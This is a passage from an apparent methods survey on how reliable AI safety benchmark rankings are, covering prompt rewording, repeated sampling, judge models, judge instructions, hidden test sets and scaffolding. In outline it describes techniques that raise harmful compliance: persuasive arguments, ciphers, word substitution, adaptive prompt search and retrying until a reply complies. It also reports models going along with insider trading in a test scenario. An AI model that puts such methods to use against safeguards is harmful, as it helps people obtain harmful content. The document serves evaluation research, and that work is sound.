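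Persuasion changed the ranking much more. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests, the fourth-lowest rate, but with 90% when the requests came with a logical argument for complying, the highest rate. However, the argument adds content to the request, and a model that reliably refuses plain requests may still be easy to persuade. The low tau therefore does not show that the original ranking was wrong about plain requests.

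In Malayalam, Gemma 7B's compliance rate rose from 18% to 73%, while Vicuna 7B's fell from 35% to 8%. Xie and colleagues attribute falls like Vicuna's to poor command of the language. The judge counted nonsense as a refusal, so a model could look safe because it did not understand the request. The ciphers are an extreme case. When requests were written as ASCII codes, GPT-4o complied with 42% of them and the other seven models with 3% or less, most likely because only GPT-4o could read them.

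*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model configurations with the same 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and with 91.5% in the style that worked best against it. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, complied with at most 58.8% in any style. Missing answers may explain part of the difference between the two models' highest rates, since VibeThinker gave no final answer to about 18% of SORRY-Bench requests in a separate test.

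Ranking models by their worst style has other drawbacks. The four sizes of Qwen3 all reached between 97.9% and 99.1% with reasoning switched on, which leaves almost no room to rank them. The most extreme prompt can also change with the test questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* that the best of 20 prompts for a model often changed when they redrew the questions.

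Rewording a harmful prompt can stop a model from refusing without making its reply harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a test of five Qwen3.5 models on harmful prompts that they had refused. Replacing some of the words eliminated between 8% and 20% of the refusals, but the share of replies that another model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points, and it did not rise for the smallest model. A ranking by refusals could therefore change with the wording while a ranking by harmful replies stayed the same.

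### A regenerated benchmark

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the AIR-Bench 2024 safety benchmark with entirely new prompts. Language models wrote requests for each risk category while imitating different kinds of people, and added an appeal to authority to some of the requests. The team then used the same judge to score 14 models on the old and new English prompts, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal.

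GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. Filters in the companies' interfaces had blocked every new prompt before it reached the model, so the new scores measure how well the filters work and cannot be used to compare the models' safety without them.

Among the other 12 models, 15 of 66 pairs changed order, which gives a tau of 0.55. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at the top of this group and Mistral Large at the bottom. Kimi K2 fell from second to seventh as its score dropped from 0.81 to 0.62, and DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20. Nine of the 15 reversals involved one or both of these models.

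Sampling error alone could explain some of the remaining reversals. Six models scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the new prompts, and with about 670 English prompts the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.02. Kimi and DeepSeek lost far more than that, but the cause is harder to identify because the new benchmark changed the requests, style and framing together and added 21 risk categories. The result is therefore better evidence about other requests of the same kind than about rewording. The closest comparison for paraphrases alone is still that of Zhou and colleagues, who found a tau of 0.6 among only five models.

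### Rewording the instruction around every item

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, kept the test items fixed and reworded the instruction template they shared. They gave seven vision-language models 15 versions of an instruction to label an input safe or unsafe. Five versions allowed only the label, five also allowed a short explanation, and five allowed an explanation in a set format.

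The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "unsafe". For the same input, the standard deviation of this probability across the 15 versions averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An input given a probability of 0.7 under one instruction could easily get 0.4 under another, which would change its label. The models were wrong most often on the inputs whose probabilities varied most.

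Differences between paraphrases with the same output format accounted for 87% of this variance, and differences between the three formats accounted for the other 13%. Even that 13% may not be an effect of format, because sorting any 15 scores into three groups of five at random would put an average of 2/14 of the variance, or about 14%, between the groups. Output format therefore seems to have made little difference in this experiment, where the label always came first, but switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers is a much larger change.

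Weng and colleagues did not test whether the models' ranking held, but their results allow a rough check. On one of the two benchmarks, they scored the models by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, first with one randomly chosen instruction and then with the average over all 15. Five of the 20 untied pairs of models changed order between the two, and the top model changed from MiniCPM to InternVL.

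Averaging over a few instructions gives much of the benefit of using all 15. A typical set of three achieved 60% of the improvement in the error measure that all 15 achieved over a typical single instruction, and a set of five achieved 76%. A tester can also reword the judge's instructions. When Zhang did so on HarmBench, the average tau between versions was 0.89.

### Models that all answer alike

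Rewording has almost no effect on some recent models. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined models' attitudes to risk. The team worries that an AI system with a high tolerance for risk may be willing to evade oversight if it could gain enough by doing so.

They tested stability with a single base item, in which a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked about each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount at which the model has no preference. A model that chooses only by average payoff has a certainty equivalent of 10, and a cautious model has a lower one.

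The team then wrote 37 structural variants, which state the same facts differently, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". They also wrote 31 semantic variants, each of which added a sentence that should not matter. One of these sentences said that a financial adviser would review the answer. That may matter, though, since a person might well choose more cautiously under review.

The first column of figures below is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest differences between certainty equivalents, in tokens. The figures for the structural and semantic variants exclude the most variable fifth.

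| Model | Repeated runs | Structural variants | Semantic variants | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by these figures, which measure spread, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Its largest shift, about 1.5 tokens, came from how the team presented the sure amounts. The wording variants shifted it by about 0.9 tokens.

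The zeros may overstate how stable the other three models are, because the sure amounts were one token apart. A model that always takes the gamble over 9 tokens and always takes 10 tokens over the gamble gets an estimate of about 9.5, wherever its real switching point lies between 9 and 10. A rewording could therefore move that point by almost a token without changing the estimate. Opus 5 varied more from run to run, which makes small shifts easier to detect.

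Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. But in their more realistic scenarios, some models were just as stable when they followed a different clear rule, such as never risking the closure of a bridge. They were less stable when the scenario left open which rule applied. A safety test could show the same pattern, since a model that refuses everything or nothing would be perfectly stable under rewording.

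If all the models give the same answer, every pair is tied, so there is no order to preserve and Kendall's tau is undefined (zero divided by zero). GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 when choosing for themselves, so the item can't rank them by caution, and more rewordings of it would not help.

Other items do separate Gemini from GPT-5.6 Sol. When choosing on behalf of a human, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell to 9.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.5. With gambles worth $10 million on average, Gemini was willing to give up about 15% of the average payoff for certainty, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. Stable results across 68 versions of one item are therefore weak evidence about results on another item, and the effective number of prompts in those 68 versions is close to one.

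### Prompts that models may have seen

A public prompt can also end up in the training data of later models. An experiment from January 2026 found that some models look less safe on a public prompt than they are, although one would expect the opposite because a developer can train a model to refuse that exact request. The researchers took a scenario published in 2024 in which a model comes under pressure to trade on inside information. They wrote 200 variants, 50 in each of four length groups from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran each prompt 100 times per model.

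Claude Sonnet 4 did not break the rules in any version of the prompt. Claude Haiku 3 broke them most often on the published prompt and variants of similar length, and less often on much shorter or longer ones. A Llama 3 model went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt, but in only about 1% on shorter variants. Qwen 3's rate was 0% on much shorter variants and about 30% on slightly shorter ones.

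The researchers suspect that the published text had entered the models' training data together with examples of the bad behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A much shorter version of the prompt may leave out some of the pressure towards the bad behaviour, so it may not be equivalent to the original. The published prompt had also worked on GPT-4, and paraphrases of a prompt known to work will often work less well. A stronger test would compare otherwise similar models trained with and without the published text. The experiment is also limited to one scenario, from which all 200 variants come.

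Whatever the cause, a ranking based on that one prompt would have placed the Llama model far lower than a ranking based on the prompt's shorter variants. A fixed set of public items can have the same problem, and the bias can differ between models. A newer model is more likely to have trained on the items, either because its developer used them to teach refusal or because they were collected with other web data. Rewording the public items can reveal such a bias, but it can't remove one that extends to close paraphrases.

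### Hidden prompts

Test designers can keep the prompts secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. It has 12,000 confidential official prompts and 12,000 practice prompts for developers. Each set is a random draw from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to look for signs of overfitting.

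The random split allows evaluators to measure overfitting. A model that has never trained on either set should have about the same harmful-response rate on both. At a rate of 5%, and if the prompts are independent, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If a model's rate is a full percentage point lower on the practice set, its developer has probably trained it on that set.

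The practice and official sets may be less separate than they look, because Ghosh and colleagues allowed the companies that supplied prompts to write some of them as variants of a common seed. If the draw split variants of a seed between the two sets, a developer could train a model on one variant in the practice set and improve its result on another in the official set. Assigning all variants of a seed to the same set would prevent this.

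Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the official prompts or checking how well they represent a hazard. Independent researchers have to work with the practice set. Latif and colleagues, for example, used 1,200 AILuminate prompts, the same number as in the public sample.

AILuminate grades systems from Poor to Excellent, and most of the grades depend on how a system's violation rate compares with a reference system's. A system is graded Good if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. Systems with similar violation rates will often share a grade, so a small change in prompts matters less than it would in a ranking, except near the boundary between two grades. Ghosh and colleagues list the choice of prompts as a source of error because a given set may suit some systems better than others, but they expect the automatic evaluator's mistakes to matter more.

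Hidden prompts are still the same for every system, while an attacker can adapt prompts to the system being attacked. In a preliminary study for the AILuminate project, the company PRISM Eval searched for wordings that would get a model to comply, and raised its success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. Models may therefore rank differently on fixed prompts than against a determined attacker.

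## Repeated replies and changed judges

A model's score can change even when the wording of every test item stays the same, because the model may reply differently or the judge may label the same reply differently. A tester can measure changes in the replies by collecting new ones and grading them as before, and changes in the labels by regrading the replies already collected.

### How often a verdict changes

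In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from HarmBench and from AdvBench, another public collection. Each model replied to every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

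Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some of these differences are only about how to classify a hedged reply. Averaged over the four models, the share was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal. A prompt counts toward the share if even one of its 20 labels differs, so the share would rise with more replies.

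Higher temperatures produced more flips. Labels differed among the five replies on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Replies can vary even at temperature 0, which should give the same reply every time, because the hardware processes prompts in batches and tiny rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%.

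For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how well a few replies predict the majority label of all 20, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. One reply matched the majority on 92.5% of prompts, three on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. With the temperature held fixed, one reply matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the replies being checked also counted toward the majority.

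A tester can estimate a harmful-response rate from one randomly sampled reply per prompt, without using a majority label. If a model complies with a harmful request on 30% of attempts, that request should add 0.3 to the expected number of harmful replies. A single sampled reply adds 0.3 on average, while the majority label is a refusal and adds 0. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, which makes sense for finding out which prompts a model fails on. For a ranking by average rate, adding new prompts is still better than adding replies under the two-level variance formula, if new prompts are available.

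Retries matter more to a malicious user. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt, 13% of the total, where at least one of the 20 replies was fully compliant. For half of these combinations, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a fully compliant reply.

### Why most flips cancel

Suppose a share f of N prompts changes verdict between two runs, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The change in the harmful-response rate then has a standard deviation of

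√(f/N)

With 400 prompts and f = 4%, 16 verdicts change, but the number of harmful replies typically rises or falls by only about four (one percentage point). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated runs at temperature 0, where 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped but the flips nearly cancelled out in the averages.

One point is still enough to reorder close models. If two models each have flips at that rate, the gap between them in a single run also has a standard deviation of one point. Two models truly 0.6 points apart on these 400 prompts would then come out in the wrong order about 27% of the time, while models 3 points apart almost never would.

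Latif and colleagues saw a ranking change in this way. They tested the original VibeThinker-3B and three versions with extra safety training, named ES, ESPG and GRPO after their training methods. They ran the same 200 prompts twice at temperature 0, with one reply per prompt, and later collected eight replies per prompt at temperature 0.6. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Version | First run | Second run | Eight replies per prompt |
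|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| ES | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| GRPO | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.3% |

GRPO ranked third in the first run and first in the second, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.33. Inconsistent grading by the judge explains little of this change. When the team had the judge grade the replies from the second run five times, all five verdicts agreed in 98.7% of cases. But at most 1% of replies were identical in the two runs.

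With eight replies per prompt, GRPO was almost level with the original in last place. Tau between this ranking and each earlier ranking is zero. Only ESPG differed significantly from the original, so the order of the other three remains uncertain. Temperature may also have contributed to the change in ranking, because at temperature 0 the models often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. In the second run, each version left 27 to 55 of the 200 prompts without a final answer.

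### A hundred replies to each prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared four models on 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, first with three replies per prompt and then with 100, both at temperature 0. With three replies, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N scored 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe. With 100 replies, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few replies per prompt can hide large differences in reliability.

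More replies make an average more precise, but they don't change its expected value. The labels for the 100 replies, converted to the scale of the first test, give scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Three replies to each of the same prompts should have given nearly the same scores, with a standard error below 0.02. The first test's scores were 0.07 and 0.10 higher, so something else must have differed between the two tests, possibly the grading.

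The ranking of these two models did not change, and GPT-OSS also stayed ahead under each of three definitions of failure.

| Replies that count as failures | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or incoherent | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were replies that avoided the request without clearly refusing it, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent. A buyer might not consider either kind a safety problem. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's failure rate from about 8% to about 3% but barely changed the rates of the other three models. An effect like this doesn't average out across prompts, and it could reorder two models that had similar failure rates at temperature 0.

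Broadwater also reports the share of prompts on which a model never failed. For every model, this share was lower with 100 replies per prompt than with fewer. It has to drop as replies are added if failures are partly random. A prompt with a 1% chance of failure per reply has a 97% chance of producing three replies without a failure, but only a 37% chance of producing 100. Testers can use this measure to rank models only if every model gives the same number of replies per prompt.

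### Choosing which prompt to repeat

A fixed number of replies per prompt wastes many of them on prompts that a model plainly always refuses. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, describe a way to spend them where they reveal more. It estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a refusal rate above a chosen threshold, such as 95%:

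1. Give each prompt's refusal rate a prior distribution, Beta(a, b). After r refusals in n replies, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r).
2. From this distribution, calculate the probability q that the prompt's refusal rate exceeds the threshold.
3. Add up q(1 − q) over all prompts. This is the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold. A prompt contributes most when q is one half and almost nothing when q is near 0 or 1.
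4. Collect the next reply on the prompt where it should reduce this variance the most, then repeat.

The method has no stopping rule, but the variance is available after every reply, so a tester can choose a target variance in advance and stop once it is reached.

Kher and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. With a threshold of 95%, the method needed no fewer replies than going through the prompts in turn. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer for the same accuracy. The model almost always refused nearly every prompt, and it takes many replies to establish that a refusal rate is very high. Starting from a uniform prior, 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 95% requires 58 refusals in a row, while a threshold of 80% requires only 13. With the lower threshold, the method could soon stop sampling the easy prompts and concentrate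 on the few uncertain ones.

The same idea works for comparing two models. Kher and colleagues simulated two systems on 50 prompts, ten of which clearly separated them, and gave both systems the same prompt at each step. With only 25 replies from each system, the method picked the better one in 84% of simulations, compared with 73% when the prompts were taken in turn. Real safety tests with rare failures would be harder. The method also treats the prompts as fixed, so its results apply only to those prompts.

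### Regrading the same replies

A judge that grades the same text twice under the same instructions rarely changes its verdict. In Larsen's data, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different verdicts on 0.4% of pairs of identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably made it less consistent.

Replacing the judge has a larger effect. Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B both graded 35,005 of the replies and gave the same label to 89% of them. Haiku labeled 8.3% of the replies as full compliance, and Llama labeled 5.6%. If their disagreements about full compliance had been random, the two rates would typically have differed by about 0.1 percentage points. They differed by 2.7 points because Haiku was usually the one that labeled a disputed reply as full compliance. More prompts would not shrink this difference, because the judges have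 different thresholds for full compliance.

Even a single judge can classify the same reply differently depending on its instructions. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The versions told the judge to assess a reply either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it the role of an expert or did not. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 versions to judge the same set of replies, which six models had given to the 400 text items of HarmBench, for a total of about 28,800 verdicts.

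| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3's rate moved by 24.2 points without any change in its replies. Most of the variation came from the wording rather than from the method or the expert role. DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% when the judge's instruction was to "evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% when it was to "decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The third wording gave the highest average rate in all four combinations. Zhang suspects that it made the judge stricter but doesn't establish why.

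Copyright requests account for most of the movement. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points between versions, while the rate for every other type of harm varied by at most 5.4. Because copyright requests make up a quarter of the items, they can account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the overall rate moved, averaged over the six models. Larsen also found copyright the least stable category. On 89% of the copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 replies received the same label. A reply that paraphrases a song or summarises a chapter is hard to classify, and a tester could reasonably rank models on copyright separately from other harms.

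### What the 12 versions did to the ranking

The rankings changed much less than the rates. The mean Kendall's tau between versions was 0.89, so on average two versions ranked fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every version, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, tied once with GPT-4.1.

Apart from ties, only two pairs of models changed order across the 12 versions. GLM-5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two versions, the same rate under one and a higher rate under nine. Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than Sonnet under 11 versions, by as much as 6.6 points, and a higher rate only under the version used for the ranking in the opening section.

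Zhang also resampled the 400 items 1,000 times and reports that GLM-5 and Sonnet swapped order in 83.6% of the resamples. This counts every resample in which at least two of the 12 versions put the pair in opposite orders, which becomes more likely as a researcher tries more versions. It is not the chance that changing the judge's instructions would reverse the pair. On the original items, two versions picked at random disagreed about the order about 27% of the time.

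By the same count, Kimi and Sonnet swapped order in 67.9% of resamples, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax did so in 51.5%. MiniMax's first place is therefore less secure than its record under the 12 versions suggests. DeepSeek's last place is secure, since no other model swapped order with it in more than 1% of resamples.

The gaps between models can change a lot even when their order stays the same. Sonnet's rate was 1.6 points above GPT-4.1's under one version of the instructions and 16.7 points above it under another. A buyer might ignore the first gap but reject Sonnet because of the second.

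Zhang collected one reply per item, so the experiment doesn't measure how much replies to the same item vary. Sonnet was the judge and may have treated its own replies differently. Most importantly, nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the experiment can show that the versions disagree but not which of them is right.

### Other judge models

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judge models, and the mean tau fell to 0.74. The lower tau combines the effects of models and wordings, so it doesn't show how much changing the judge model alone would matter. For example, GLM-5 gave the highest rates, with an average of 14.2%, but it received only the third wordings. Sonnet's average with the same wordings was about 17%, so GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet.

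Latif and colleagues gave the same replies to three judge models. Claude Haiku labelled about 23% of them unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. The judges still ranked the tested models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Even with correlations that high, judges can disagree about the order of models close together in the ranking. For three versions of the open model OLMo 3, Haiku's unsafe rates were 46%, 50% and 67%, while the GPT judge's were 41%, 33% and 31%, which puts the versions in the opposite order.

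Judges also respond to details that should make no difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewording the safety policy given to a judge changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items, and that the affected items differed between judges. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

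Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of harm that differed from their existing safety standards. A company that writes its own policy for a judge may therefore get a ranking that still depends largely on the judge's usual standards.

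### Checking a judge against people

Researchers need human labels to check whether a judge is right. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. For harmful compliance, Cohen's kappa between the person and the judge was 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa between the two judges that Larsen compared was 0.62.

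A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still be biased. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called a harmful reply safe. If a judge misses one in ten of every model's harmful replies, true harmful-reply rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 9% and 18%, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. But a judge may miss a larger share of one model's harmful replies, for example because that model surrounds them with warnings, and this could change the order. A tester therefore has to check the judge separately for each model.

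A panel of judges does not replace these checks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and found several kinds of harmful request on which the judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong. People don't have to label every reply, however. In Zhang's experiment, labelling only the replies on which the 12 versions disagreed would show which version came closest to human judgement.

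## Splitting the variance: when more items stop helping

New items, rewordings, repeated replies and different judges can all reorder models, but most experiments change only one of these at a time. A tester with a fixed budget needs to know which of them causes the most error. Generalizability theory measures their effects in the same units. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in 1972 for psychological tests, where a person's score may depend on the questions, the examiner and the day. Applied to AI models, it splits the variance of the scores into parts, which testers can use to predict how stable a ranking would be with more items, more templates or both.

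### The generalizability coefficient

Suppose every model answers the same n_i items, and every item appears in the same n_t shared templates. One model's result on one item in one template is then a sum of eight parts:

result = average + item + template + item-by-template + model + model-by-item + model-by-template + residual

The first four parts are the same for every model. A request that tempts all models equally, or a template that makes all of them 5 points more compliant, raises every score by the same amount and leaves the order alone. These parts drop out of a ranking as long as every model gets the same items in the same templates. The other four parts differ between models, and the generalizability coefficient compares their variances:

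G = V_model / (V_model + V_model-by-item/n_i + V_model-by-template/n_t + V_residual/(n_i × n_t))

- V_model is the variance of the models' long-run averages over all items and templates of the kind in question. These are the differences that a ranking should show.
- V_model-by-item comes from particular weaknesses, for example if one model tends to forge documents and another to write phishing emails. It averages out over more items.
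- V_model-by-template arises when a template affects some models more than others. Every item in the test carries the template, so only more templates average it out.
- V_residual covers everything else, including the luck of a single reply. It shrinks with every added combination of item and template.

G is also the expected correlation between the models' scores in two separate tests, each with its own items and templates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (2/π) × arcsin(G). Researchers often require a coefficient of 0.80 for decisions about individuals. A G of 0.80 gives a tau of about 0.59, which means roughly a fifth of model pairs would change order between the two tests.

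A test with little noise can still have a low coefficient if the models score alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of only 0.60 for one safety score, although the raters agreed well. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, so V_model was small.

Errors that shift every model's score equally don't affect a ranking, but they still matter for a claim about a level, such as "this model's harmful-response rate is below 5%". Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the error in an average safety score, using 141 replies from four models to AILuminate prompts. Differences between three judge models made up 43.8% of the variance. We can infer little about rankings from this figure, because a judge that is equally strict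 with every model doesn't change their order. Messing pooled the four models' replies, so the analysis can't show whether any judge was stricter with one model than with another.

### An invented case

Suppose a harmful reply scores 100 and a safe one scores 0, so the average score is the percentage of harmful replies. Suppose also that V_model is 4, V_model-by-item is 100, V_model-by-template is 4 and V_residual is 200. A V_model of 4 means that the models' long-run rates of harmful replies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

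| Items | Templates | Prompts per model | G | Expected tau between two such tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

In the first row, G is 4/(4 + 0.25 + 4 + 0.5). The choice of template adds as much variance as the real differences between models, while the two terms that depend on items add only 0.75 together. Using ten times as many items removes most of that 0.75 but doesn't reduce the template term, so G can't exceed 4/8, or 0.50, with a single template, no matter how many items are used. Using ten templates reduces the template term from 4 to 0.4.

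With one template, the two item terms add up to 300/n_i. At 75 items, this equals the template term, which is 4. With more than 75 items, most of the error comes from the template.

With a budget of 400 prompts, running the same 40 items in all ten templates does slightly better than running 400 items in one template, but using only 40 items raises the model-by-item term to 2.5. Splitting 400 items across the ten templates, with a different 40 in each, avoids this. The error terms are then 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and G is 0.78. Each item has to appear in the same template for every model, or effects that should cancel will not.

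A tester who uses only one template won't notice the problem, because the spread between the models then includes both V_model and V_model-by-template, which both persist from item to item. New items in the same template would reproduce the ranking well, with a coefficient of 8/8.75, or 0.91. A company that will use its model only in that template can rely on this figure, but the coefficient for other templates is 0.46. Bootstrapping the items would be just as misleading, because every resample comes from the same template.

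Separating V_model from V_model-by-template takes at least two templates. The covariance between the models' scores on two different sets of items from the same template estimates V_model plus V_model-by-template. If the two sets come from different templates, the covariance estimates V_model alone. Subtracting the second covariance from the first gives an estimate of V_model-by-template.

### Separate rewordings and shared templates

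The large benefit of ten templates is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which ten wordings of each of 40 requests gave only as much information as about 63 unrelated prompts. In that calculation, every request had its own rewordings, so their effects partly cancel over the whole test. These effects belong in the residual, which shrinks with more items just as it does with more wordings.

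A shared template shifts a model's score on every item, and nothing within the test offsets that shift. Setting V_model-by-template to zero in the invented case removes this shift. Then 400 items with one wording each give a coefficient of 0.84, while 40 items with ten wordings each give only 0.57.

Templates don't always matter this much. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compared models over 100 prompt variants and found that the choice of benchmark subjects affected the comparison more than the choice of variants. On such a test, adding questions from new subjects would help more than adding prompt variants.

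### Answer format and deployment set-up

Many safety benchmarks put their items in multiple-choice form, while users mostly ask open questions. Products also wrap models in scaffolds, which are programs that divide up tasks, offer tools or check answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of both. The main experiment tested six models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) in four set-ups:

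- In the direct set-up, the model answers in a single call.
- In ReAct, it can reason and use simple tools for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the task into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The four benchmarks were BBQ (800 questions about social bias), TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions), a sycophancy benchmark (500 questions that test whether a model sides with the user's stated opinions), and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 replies.

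Map-reduce lowered the overall share of safe answers by 7.3 points, and the other two scaffolds lowered it by less than one. These averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama's from 11.0% to 29.8%. With 500 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling error can't explain shifts this large. Five models had usable sycophancy results, and three of their ten pairs changed order between the direct set-up and map-reduce, which gives a tau of 0.4. Only one of the three pairs, Opus and GPT-5.2, had a clear gap in both set-ups.

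Part of the cause was the answer format. In map-reduce, the calls for the parts of a question rarely included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but Llama recovered nothing.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 items. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers for five models combined, and includes MMLU, a test of knowledge, for comparison.

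| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the difference in grading.

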